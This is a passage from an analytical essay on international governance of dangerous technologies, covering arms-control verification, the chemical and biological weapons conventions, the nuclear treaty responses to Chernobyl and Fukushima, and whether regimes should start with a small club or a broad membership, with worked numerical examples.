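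Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state will comply if

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other state could offer for complying, *G* is the gain from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

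Suppose *p* is 10%, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. Monitors need about a 22% chance of detecting an effort in progress if the weapons are worth 40, and about a 67% chance if they are worth 80. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 50% chance of success would reveal so much about the country's defences that its rival would rather attack than keep the deal. Then only the less valuable weapon can be controlled, although both governments would prefer a deal to an arms race in each case.

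The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. Aircraft factories, however, could switch from civilian to military production, so France insisted on inspections for any agreement that also covered land and air forces. Britain refused them, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its military stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers ended up with a piecemeal arrangement, covering large warships but not land or air forces, because they could not safely show each other enough to verify a wider one.

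Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors learn. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. At a Soviet missile plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

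Coe and Vaynman also apply the argument to Iraq. Inspectors had to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that hid weapons programmes. But that office also protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. His obstruction made American officials more certain that he had weapons, though he no longer did. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because the United States also had other reasons for wanting a new government in Iraq.

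A trusted third party can limit what inspections reveal by reporting only whether a state has complied. This favours a standing body, whichever approach created it. But the body has to withhold what it learns from its most powerful members, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits in Iraq to coordinate with opponents of the regime.

Technology only partly explains any of these outcomes. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change within a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make rivals more willing to sign agreements and affect how much inspection they demand. The rise of Mikhail Gorbachev fits this argument, since the Soviet Union accepted inspections of both missiles and chemical plants while he was in power.

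### Several hazards and their effects on each other

When a technology has one main hazard, negotiators can focus on a single issue. Synthetic biology raises several issues, including new weapons, escaped organisms and disputes over genetic data, and each involves different ministries. One treaty covering them all would give governments more chances to trade concessions on one issue for gains on another, but it would also give every government more reasons to refuse. So the number of hazards alone does not determine whether states should combine the rules.

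Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, study spillovers, the effects that cooperation on one issue has on another. A spillover is positive if progress on one issue helps with the other, and negative if it gets in the way. They conclude that only negative spillovers encourage states to combine the rules for the two issues, contrary to the conventional view that both kinds do.

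A case much simpler than their model shows the basic reasoning. Suppose one group of states runs a pact that spreads a technology for peaceful use, and another runs a pact that limits its misuse. Each group can choose an ambitious programme, worth 10 to itself, or a moderate one, worth 7. Combining the two pacts leaves each group 1 worse off because it requires extra negotiation.

| | Effect of each programme on the other group | Separate pacts | Joined pacts |
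| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative spillover | Ambitious −6, moderate −1 | Both choose ambitious: 10 − 6 = 4 each | Both choose moderate: 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 each |
| Positive spillover | Ambitious +3, moderate +1 | Both choose ambitious: 10 + 3 = 13 each | Both choose ambitious: 10 + 3 − 1 = 12 each |

When spillovers are negative, each group pursues its own programme too far unless the two bargain together. Positive spillovers can also justify joining if separate bodies do too little of something that helps both, but if each group already does what the other wants, joining only leaves both worse off. Suppose there were a third programme worth 8 to the group that ran it and 7 to the other group. Neither group would choose it alone, because each has another programme worth 10 to it, but joined pacts could have both groups run the third programme, which would give each 8 + 7 − 1 = 14 after subtracting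 1 for joining.

Nuclear technology has a clear negative spillover, since exporting reactors also spreads skills and materials that a country could use for a bomb. States addressed peaceful nuclear technology and weapons control together in the work of the IAEA and in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers access to peaceful technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. In biology, watching for natural outbreaks also helps doctors notice a deliberate one. Health officials and weapons negotiators do not need to merge their institutions for that purpose if they share reports.

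States can also deal with a negative spillover between two sets of rules by changing only one of them. They resolved the conflict over hydrofluorocarbons by amending the ozone treaty, without merging it with the climate agreements. Merging agreements is most useful where each side must keep making concessions to the other, as with nuclear exports and inspections.

### How fast the technology changes

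Rapid change can make a detailed rule obsolete before enough countries have ratified it. Rabitz finds that international rules on modified organisms are falling behind new methods of plant breeding and treatments that switch off genes in pests. Rapid change can also invalidate a judgement that was sound when states made it. The Outer Space Treaty had no inspections because officials could recognise weapons in orbit, but within about ten years they could no longer tell whether many kinds of spacecraft were weapons.

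Fast change also weakens part of Rabitz's argument. If a field keeps producing new methods, uncertainty does not steadily decline, and governments may never know enough to agree. Waiting is then a worse choice than it would be for a technology that stabilises.

For fast-moving technologies, an easy way to revise the rules probably matters more than how much the original treaty covers. A broad ban based on purpose, with lists that are easy to update, could suit other fast-changing fields besides chemical weapons, so states would not necessarily have to regulate every new method separately.

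### Biological weapons as a test

Chemical and biological weapons are worth comparing because largely the same governments discussed both in Geneva from the late 1960s. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately in 1968, the United States renounced them the next year, and the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

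The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

Negotiations on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had prepared a draft with compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the protocol would not improve their ability to detect cheating and would put defence and business secrets at risk. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and talks on a binding protocol did not resume. In 2022 the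 convention's members set up a new working group, which is considering verification again.

The two American objections correspond closely to the problems of detection and disclosure, which gives the theories some support, but governments often give technical reasons for political decisions. The new Bush administration distrusted several multilateral agreements and had also rejected the Kyoto Protocol that year. But the United States had accepted inspections of its chemical industry four years earlier, so a general dislike of inspections does not fully explain its decision.

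Inspections raised similar worries about trade secrets in the chemical industry and in biotechnology, yet Vaynman and Volpe place the two technologies in different groups. They consider chemical weapons controllable because armies used them for few purposes, but put modern biotechnology among the cases with almost no prospect of agreement. However, they also describe biological weapons as handled by specialised military units with narrow tasks, and both technologies are widespread in civilian industry. The extent of military and civilian use alone therefore does not clearly separate the two cases. Vaynman and Volpe treat the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it lacks verification, so the theory mainly concerns agreements that states can check and is less useful for predicting whether they will sign any agreement.

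The physical differences between chemical and biological weapons explain more. A chemical arsenal runs to many tonnes and requires particular ingredients that companies trade in bulk. A small sample of a germ, however, can grow into a dangerous quantity in equipment that also makes vaccines or beer. A government can destroy the evidence before an inspection and later regrow the germ from a frozen sample, so finding nothing is weak evidence that it has no weapons programme. Biological weapons also have no equivalent of fissile material, so a group of supplier countries has less to control.

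Whether the separate biological treaty did harm depends on what states could have agreed to instead. The Soviet Union resisted mandatory inspections on demand until 1987, so states almost certainly could not have agreed on a combined treaty with strong inspections in 1972, and the realistic alternative was a long wait. The separate treaty banned biological weapons two decades earlier and let the chemical talks continue, although it may also have reduced the pressure to find a way to verify the biological ban. Both treaties cover toxins such as ricin, a poison from castor beans, so they leave no gap between them.

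The biological case also does not fit Rabitz's second stage. More than 50 years after the convention opened for signature, its central ban still has no verification system, although the science has spread to many countries. Continuing change in biology may have kept uncertainty high, or the spread of the technology may have complicated inspections faster than it aligned governments' interests.

The features favour different arrangements for the three technologies. The last row of the table is a judgement based on these cases, and it assumes that the most powerful states want at least some control.

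| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce input | Yes: fissile material from a few large plants | Partly: some ingredients are traceable, but many have ordinary uses | No: living agents reproduce |
| Peaceful and military uses | Hard to tell apart until the last steps | Hard to tell apart in factories; large stockpiles are easier to find | Very hard to tell apart |
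| Secrets at risk from inspection | Modest at civilian plants, serious at weapons sites | Mainly trade secrets | Trade secrets and defensive research |
| Separate hazards | Weapons, accidents, waste and theft | Weapons, industrial accidents and pollution | Weapons, laboratory accidents, modified organisms and natural disease |
| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate | Fast |
| What the features favour | Early control of the input by suppliers, with inspections open to all states | One comprehensive weapons treaty with inspections and lists that are easy to revise | A broad ban on weapons, separate rules for other hazards, and strong links between them |

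## Which features of an incident shape the arrangement that follows?

States responded very differently to the two worst nuclear power accidents, although both reached the top level of the international accident scale. The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, led to two treaties within five months in 1986. The meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 led to a non-binding declaration. Both accidents involved nuclear power, so its physical features cannot explain the difference. Part of the explanation lies in the incidents themselves, and part in what states had already agreed by the time each one happened.

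### Focusing events

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws political attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 while studying how issues reach the US Congress, and he used it loosely to cover disasters, symbols that caught on, and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it. Under his definition, given in full in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm affects, or could affect, a particular place or group. Policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time as the public, so officials have little chance to settle on an account of it in private.

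Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will get. He accepts in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) that the theory can be applied only in retrospect, usually by measuring what happened in the two years after the event, so it is more useful for explaining old treaties than for predicting new ones.

Attention does not always lead to action. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil on the coast of Alaska, and Congress ended a long deadlock by passing a new oil pollution law the next year. School shootings also get enormous attention, but they seldom change American law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues list several things that make an event more influential, including its suddenness, its severity, the way people frame its cause, and the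 institutions already working on the subject. They also cite research suggesting that a single event seldom makes reform possible, and that it usually takes repeated experience of the same problem.

Most of this research concerns the United States, where one legislature can act for the whole country. A treaty requires many governments to pay attention at once and see the event as their own problem. Fukushima revived arguments about nuclear power in Europe and the United States as well as Japan, but Birkland notes that countries drew different conclusions from it.

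### Four nuclear accidents

In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government hid the accident for about three decades, and the explosion had no visible effect on international rules.

People around the world heard about the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, but little radiation escaped and no other country was in danger. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States then asked the IAEA to convene experts to prepare a convention on safety and emergency assistance. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the IAEA's members expected a binding agreement to take a long time, so they settled for advisory guidelines first. Governments had also felt less need for binding rules on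 reactors than on aircraft or ships, because a reactor stays in one country.

Chernobyl undermined that reasoning. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the wind carried fallout over much of Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government announced the accident only after that. On 26 September, after four months of negotiation, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. The first requires a state to immediately notify others of an accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The second requires a state asked for help to promptly say whether it will help and on what terms.

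The missing rule was obvious, since the Soviet Union had not warned its neighbours. The remedy also placed little burden on states, which had to report their accidents but could decide how much help to give. Negotiators had the earlier guidelines to work from and the IAEA as a place to meet. The government responsible for the accident also wanted an agreement, and Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy.

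The notification convention took effect within a month, but only three states had to join for it to do so. It had 80 parties by May 1998, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1998). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136, four of them international organisations.

Rules on running reactors took much longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Some governments had wanted it to cover the whole nuclear fuel cycle, but negotiators confined it to civil power plants on land and left radioactive waste to a separate convention, which followed in 1997. The safety convention sets general duties, such as maintaining a legal framework for safety, and its parties review each other's reports at least every three years. It doesn't refer to detailed technical standards, because its drafters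 feared that fixed standards would lead to "stagnation". Omitting them avoided one form of lock-in, but it also meant that later negotiators had no binding level of safety to raise.

States built this arrangement in pieces after a disaster, and the parts fitted together fairly well. The IAEA hosted the negotiations, the waste convention copied the structure of the safety convention, and in 1988 a joint protocol connected two older sets of rules on liability for nuclear damage. Coverage of the countries that mattered was also nearly complete, and by 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined the safety convention.

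Its weakness was the content of the rules. Early pessimism about the reviews now looks partly justified, though the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's 2006 volume dismissed it as ill-founded. At the 2008 review meeting, other countries criticised Japan over falsified inspection data and urged it to check how well its reactors could withstand earthquakes, according to documents described in Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. Those countries could not make Japan follow their advice.

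### Why Fukushima did not change the treaty

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. The IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that September, and nearly all countries with reactors reassessed their plants or promised to. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the safety convention. Under it, designers of new plants would have to aim to prevent accidents and avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. States would have to apply the same aims to existing plants when deciding on improvements.

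A one-day conference in Vienna in February 2015 could not reach consensus on the proposal and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, as the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland* (2015) records. The declaration's aims for new plants are similar to the proposal's. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". States also agreed to cover these principles in their reports and reviews. The Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, called the outcome a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. Much of the Swiss wording survived, but without legal force.

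The cost of refitting old reactors was a major obstacle. Bloomberg reported in October 2014 that the main French power company was spending about $13 billion on extra protection for 59 reactors, or roughly $220 million each. American companies expected to spend about $3 billion on around 100 reactors, or $30 million each. Diplomats said the United States and Russia were working together to block the amendment, despite their dispute over Ukraine. American officials feared it would make their country's plants look less safe. China and India, which were building new reactors and had less to lose from rules on old ones, gave the proposal some support. The Japan Times (2015) reported that opponents also argued an amendment would stall in national parliaments.

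An amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, warned that a "two tiered" regime would be a clear loss. The parties in effect accepted weaker commitments to avoid a gap in coverage. That was reasonable if countries with many old reactors would not have ratified the amendment, because the stricter rule would then not have applied to many of the plants that most needed it.

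The slower response to Fukushima does not by itself show that it was a weaker focusing event than Chernobyl, because the two responses addressed different problems. The quick treaties of 1986 dealt with warnings and assistance, while the Swiss amendment dealt with reactor design, on which states had moved slowly after Chernobyl too. Fukushima's fallout also landed mainly on Japan and the Pacific Ocean, so fewer governments faced contamination at home.

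The existing convention also mattered. Negotiators in 1986 were filling a gap, but in 2015 they had to change a treaty whose members had built their industries around its loose duties. Rabitz expects rules on a mature technology to become more binding without changing much in substance. The new principles after Fukushima did not become binding, so this theory explains the resistance to change better than it explains the legal form of the result.

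### Fear of theft after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments worry that terrorists might steal nuclear material, although the attacks themselves had involved none. No failure in a nuclear plant had exposed a rule that needed fixing. The danger also concerned police, customs and intelligence services as well as nuclear regulators, so governments responded through many forums.

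In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to protect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials. In 2005 states adopted the treaty on nuclear terrorism and amended an older convention on protecting nuclear material. That convention had mainly covered international transport, and the amendment extended it to domestic storage and nuclear plants. Like-minded governments started voluntary programmes to share expertise and stop smuggling. The IAEA wrote non-binding guidance, and national leaders held four summits between 2010 and 2016.

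The attacks sped up some work already under way. According to the IAEA Bulletin, a UN committee had examined a Russian draft of the nuclear terrorism treaty in February 1998. This fits Birkland's view that focusing events can speed up existing trends but don't create new policies by themselves.

In *A Convention on Nuclear Security* (2015), Brill and Bernhard, former American and Danish ambassadors to the IAEA, argued that the resulting patchwork was inadequate because it had no binding common standards for securing material, no process for assessing whether states met their responsibilities, and no body to review the arrangement as a whole. They and other experts drafted a model convention to supply all three. The convention would give binding force to principles that IAEA members had endorsed in 2012 and create a conference of the parties that could add protocols. It would not absorb the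 existing treaties, because their memberships differed and combining them might produce a "labyrinth of obligations".

Some critics thought a new convention would be too hard to achieve. In reply, Brill and Bernhard pointed to the ozone treaties, which a fairly small group of states negotiated and nearly every country later joined. Other critics wanted governments to implement the existing agreements properly first. Brill and Bernhard replied that even perfect implementation would not cover what those agreements left out.

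Neakrase (2021) gives the main reply in *The Global Nuclear Security Architecture*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and campaign group. Supporters of a single treaty had found no country willing to take it forward, and states could gradually extend the existing patchwork instead. Some progress supported this view. The number of countries with material usable in weapons had fallen from 32 in 2012 to 22, and 39 countries had promised to put the main IAEA guidance into national rules. The United States also supplied nuclear material only on condition that recipients complied with some of that guidance, and it visited sites to check that they did. A supplier can therefore make a voluntary standard compulsory for its customers without a treaty.

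The patchwork still had serious gaps. By June 2021, 125 countries had ratified the amended convention on nuclear material, but 36 parties to the original convention had not. Only 56 of the 125 had given the IAEA the required information about their laws. Political attention had also declined after the last summit.

Neakrase agrees with Brill and Bernhard that all states should follow common standards. They mainly disagree about what states would accept, and on the evidence available in 2021, Neakrase was right. The proposed convention would also have left the largest gap open. About 83% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material was military, mostly outside international security arrangements, and the convention would have let each government decide how far to include its own military material.

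### A hidden programme in Iraq

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme discredited the inspections meant to prevent such programmes, even though the programme caused no radiation disaster. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they had mostly been checking the nuclear material that Iraq declared.

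States fixed this weakness within the IAEA. In 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors could request access to undeclared sites. North Korea refused one such request the next year, which showed that the power was hard to use against a determined government. The agency then adopted new methods, such as testing dust for traces of nuclear material, and in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept the protocol must declare more of their nuclear activities and open more places to inspectors, often at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

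The failure was specific, and the IAEA already had inspectors and legal agreements to build on. Stronger inspections also placed little burden on the most powerful states, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections. Even so, the reform took six years and two incidents. Each country has to accept the protocol separately. Brazil and Egypt have long declined, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Gaps in coverage can therefore appear within a single institution as well as between separate ones.

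### Three crises outside the nuclear field

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues studied three other crises for Chatham House, a British research institute, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). They consider binding international rules on AI close to impossible under current conditions, so they wanted to know what a future AI crisis might make possible.

| Crisis | What happened | International result |
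| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Banks failed and credit froze in the major economies at the same time | A new Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals | Very little, though Britain reorganised its own response to cyberattacks |
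| COVID-19, 2019–22 | More than 7 million people died, by official counts, and national policies varied widely | A later pandemic agreement with weak or non-binding commitments on vaccines and funding |

Wilkinson and colleagues use four factors to explain whether a crisis leads to effective governance. The first is framing, because governments can justify joint action more easily if people see a shared threat instead of an isolated failure. The second is legitimate authority, which someone must have so that decisions do not stall. The third is existing channels, such as international forums and emergency procedures, which let governments carry out those decisions. The fourth is incentives, because the main participants need reasons to keep the reforms once attention fades.

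The financial crisis fits best because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed, and their members faced similar losses. But the Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations, and the Basel rules apply only where national authorities adopt them. The case therefore shows that a crisis can produce common standards quickly, but not that it can produce a binding treaty. Poorer countries had little influence over the new rules, although the crisis had harmed them too.

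WannaCry is a poor example of a crisis that changed international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it "produced minimal international governance", but credit it with helping to clarify which targets states should not attack. A UN expert group had already developed the relevant norms by 2015, two years before the attack. The attack may have strengthened support for them, but that is hard to measure. The case is more useful as evidence about national responses to a narrow technical problem.

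In the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic, DeLeo and colleagues argued that it did not meet the usual definition of a focusing event. Experts had expected a pandemic, and the harm spread everywhere over a long period instead of striking one place suddenly. The weak international response might therefore reflect the kind of crisis it was as much as the weakness of the World Health Organization. Its members did rewrite their binding rules on disease outbreaks in 2005, after the much smaller SARS epidemic, although they had begun that revision in the 1990s.

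The paper's explanation also changes. After describing the cases, Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the success in finance to harm that affected the major economies alike, existing institutions, a clear understanding of the cause, and concentrated authority. Equal harm is a more useful condition than aligned incentives because observers can often see who has suffered before negotiations begin. Aligned incentives explain very little if the only evidence for them is that states reached an agreement. Three cases are also too few to establish which of the four conditions matters, especially when the clearest success had all four and the clearest failure lacked most.

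Their account of Chernobyl also needs qualifying. They write that Cold War tensions had blocked binding nuclear safety conventions until the disaster. Those tensions may have contributed, but records from after Three Mile Island also show that governments expected negotiations to be slow and treated reactor safety as a national matter. A crisis may lead to an agreement more easily when governments have merely given it low priority than when they strongly oppose it.

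### Disasters without treaties

On the night of 2 December 1984 in Bhopal, India, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant majority-owned by an American company and killed thousands of people. The explosion and acute radiation sickness at Chernobyl 16 months later killed about 30, although radiation has since caused further deaths. States did not promptly adopt a global treaty after Bhopal. In 1993 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents, but only about 20 countries have ratified it.

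Bhopal led the United States to pass a law in 1986 requiring companies to tell local communities about dangerous chemicals, and it led chemical firms in several countries to adopt a voluntary safety programme. But the gas stayed in India, so other governments could treat the disaster as a failure of one company or of Indian regulation. The company blamed sabotage, while the Indian government blamed the plant's design and management, and much of the dispute moved to the courts. No international body had a role in chemical plants comparable to the IAEA's in nuclear ones.

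A much less deadly accident brought faster cooperation in Europe. In November 1986 firefighters' water washed pesticides from a burning warehouse near Basel, Switzerland, into the Rhine. The fire killed no one, but the chemicals killed fish far downstream. Within a year, the countries along the river agreed on a joint programme to clean it up. They already had a commission for the Rhine, founded in 1950.

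The nuclear field also has neglected cases. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died from the radiation. Brazil was the first country to receive help under the assistance convention adopted after Chernobyl. States later wrote a code of conduct on radioactive sources, but it is voluntary.

Researchers who start with successful treaties and look back for the incidents behind them will miss cases like Bhopal and Goiânia. They may conclude that a common feature is important when it makes no difference. If ten of 100 serious accidents led to a treaty, for example, a feature found in all ten might be just as common among the other 90.

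| Feature of the accident | Present in the 10 that led to a treaty | Present in the 90 that did not | Chance of a treaty with the feature | Chance without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy news coverage | 9 | 81 | 9 in 90, or 10% | 1 in 10, or 10% |
| Harm across a border | 8 | 12 | 8 in 20, or 40% | 2 in 80, or 2.5% |

Harm that crossed a border made a treaty 16 times as likely, while news coverage made no difference. These findings depend on comparing the ten treaties with the 90 failures. News coverage preceded nine of the ten treaties, so someone who studied only those would conclude that it mattered most.

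Studying only crises has the opposite problem of leaving out arrangements that did not follow a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues claim that international regimes have rarely emerged from foresight alone, but we cannot tell from their three crises how often foresight succeeds. The Chicago Convention on aviation came from planning for the growth of air travel, so a sample of disasters would not include it.

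### Comparing incidents in pairs

Similar incidents with different results offer a better test, although none of the available pairs is a clean experiment.

| Feature | Incidents compared | Difference in the result | Other possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Kyshtym and Chernobyl | No agreement after the first, two treaties after the second | Kyshtym's fallout stayed in the Soviet Union, and East–West relations had changed by 1986 |
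| Harm across borders | Bhopal and the Rhine fire | No prompt global treaty after the first, a joint programme after the second | The Rhine countries were few and rich, and already had a commission |
| A clear cause | Iraq in 1991 and the fear of theft after 2001 | Reform within one body in the first case, a patchwork in the second | The IAEA already had a legal role in checking for weapons, but not in security |
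| A body ready to act | Chernobyl and Bhopal | Two treaties within five months after the first, one little-used convention after nine years following the second | Chernobyl also spread harm across borders |

The evidence is strongest for spillover across borders. When an incident harms people or contaminates land in other countries, their governments have a reason to demand rules from the state responsible. Visibility appears to be necessary when public pressure drives the response, but Three Mile Island and Bhopal show that it is not enough.

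When an incident has a clear cause, that cause seems to influence what the new rules cover more than how strict they are. The Soviet delay in announcing Chernobyl led to a duty to notify other states of nuclear accidents, and Iraq's hidden nuclear work led to wider inspections. This makes the first remedy relevant to the incident, but it can leave states preparing for a repeat of it. The emergency conventions adopted after Chernobyl, for example, did little to improve the design of other reactors.

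An existing institution speeds up negotiations and can keep separate agreements connected, as the IAEA did after Chernobyl. But it also needs authority over the subject. The IAEA was much less able to unify nuclear security after 2001 because governments treated security as a national responsibility and gave the agency no power to impose standards.

Shared harm helps only if states also find the cost of the remedy acceptable. After Chernobyl in 1986, almost any government could promise at little expense to report accidents. After Fukushima, a binding international duty to bring old reactors up to the standard of new ones would have cost countries with old reactors far more than countries building new ones, and the two with the most influence over the talks resisted. Neither accident produced such a duty.

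## What happens when partners are added over time?

When states cannot get everyone to accept a strict rule, a few can adopt it and admit others later. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, began with seven governments and now has 48. Political scientists disagree about whether such a group ends up with stricter rules than a treaty open to everyone from the start.

### Admitting the most committed states first

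Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) made the main argument for starting small in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. In their model, states differ in how much they want to cooperate, and members vote on one rule that applies to all. A group that starts with the most committed states and admits the rest in order of commitment ends up with a stricter rule than a group that starts with everyone.

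Much of this result comes from the voting rule, since a change takes a two-thirds majority. Suppose eleven states are numbered from most to least committed, and members keep tightening the rule as long as two-thirds of them want it tighter. If all eleven start together, a change takes eight votes, and they stop at the level state 8 prefers because only seven states want to go further. If the first five start alone, a change takes four votes, and they reach the stricter level that state 4 prefers. They then admit the other six one at a time. With all eleven in, seven of them (states 5 to 11) would prefer a weaker rule, but weakening it takes eight votes, so the stricter rule stays.

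The order in which the eleven states join therefore changes the rule they end up with. But this happens only if states 6 to 11 are willing to join under a rule they would have voted against, so the club has to offer them something.

A smaller example shows how much depends on that offer. Five states would accept rules with a strictness of at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, where 0 means no rule. If all five negotiate one rule by consensus, they agree on 2. The first two alone can agree on 8. Suppose membership also brings benefits, such as easier access to the members' technology, for which each state would accept 3 more units of strictness. The third state will then accept up to 9, so it joins. The fourth will accept only 7 and the fifth only 5, so both stay out. Average strictness across the five states is 4.8, compared with 2 under the consensus treaty, but the fourth and fifth states are at 0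 instead of 2.

If joining is worth 6 units, the fifth state will accept exactly 8 and all five will join. Members can sometimes raise the value of joining, as members of the ozone treaty did by limiting trade with states outside it.

### When states can accept different duties

The argument for starting small assumes that every member must follow the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that many treaties do not require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, gave countries different emission limits. If two states are keen to clean up a shared sea and a third is not, letting the first two pollute more does not attract the third, which wants permission to pollute. A treaty can give the third state a looser limit and keep the others' limits strict.

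In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each state it invites, and bargaining continues until all of them accept. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2, although the fifth state still emits 1.34. If the other four leave it out, the total is about 3.5, partly because the fifth state pollutes more and partly because the other four cut less. When the fifth state joins, its reduction benefits the others, and they accept tighter limits in return.

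Gilligan acknowledges an important limitation of the model. The fifth state would do slightly better outside the treaty, polluting as it liked while the others cut back. It joins only because, in the model, no treaty takes effect until every invited state has accepted. Real treaties usually need only a certain number of ratifications, so a reluctant state can often wait for the others to go ahead.

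Gilligan also cites arrangements that started broad. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89% of the world's market economies, and its founders did not try to restrict it to the most committed countries. The European Union's single currency required one monetary policy for everyone, though governments did discuss letting a "hard core" go first. These examples fit the theory, but they are a weak test of it because Gilligan chose them to illustrate it.

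Later research also questions the idea of a simple trade-off between membership and strictness. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, 2013) call the idea "too simple and probably misleading", because an agreement can be demanding in several ways. Chacha and Nussipov (*The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*) argue that in trade, the trade-off affects only the first agreement among a group of states. If that holds for other subjects, a large membership is a bigger obstacle at the beginning than later, which gives some support to starting small.

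Partners can accept different duties for some problems but not for others. A country's cut in pollution helps even if its neighbour cuts less. Export controls are weaker when suppliers' rules differ, because a buyer refused by a strict supplier can go to a lenient one. Suppliers of the same item therefore need nearly the same rule, and the assumption that Gilligan criticises is reasonable for them.

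### Whether one unregulated state can endanger everyone

The best of the five states' possible outcomes depends on how the technology does harm. Suppose an accident in any one state would harm all five, and a state with no rule has a 10% chance of an accident in a decade. In the fourth column below, each unit of strictness lowers that chance by one percentage point. In the last column, only basic precautions reduce the risk, so a rule of strictness 2 lowers the chance to 1%, and stricter rules lower it no further.

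| Route | Strictness in the five states | Average | Chance of an accident if every unit helps equally | Chance if only basic precautions help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All together, one rule | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 34% | 5% |
| Two start, joining worth 3 | 8, 8, 8, 0, 0 | 4.8 | 24% | 21% |
| Two start, joining worth 6 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 10% | 5% |
| All together, separate duties | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | 19% | 5% |
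| Three in a club, with a minimum rule for everyone | 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 | 5.6 | 20% | 5% |

A club may therefore still be the better choice even when one state could endanger all the others. If every unit of strictness helps equally, the club of three is safer than the weak treaty, even though it leaves two states completely unregulated. If basic precautions provide most of the benefit, the weak treaty is about four times as safe, because it covers every state.

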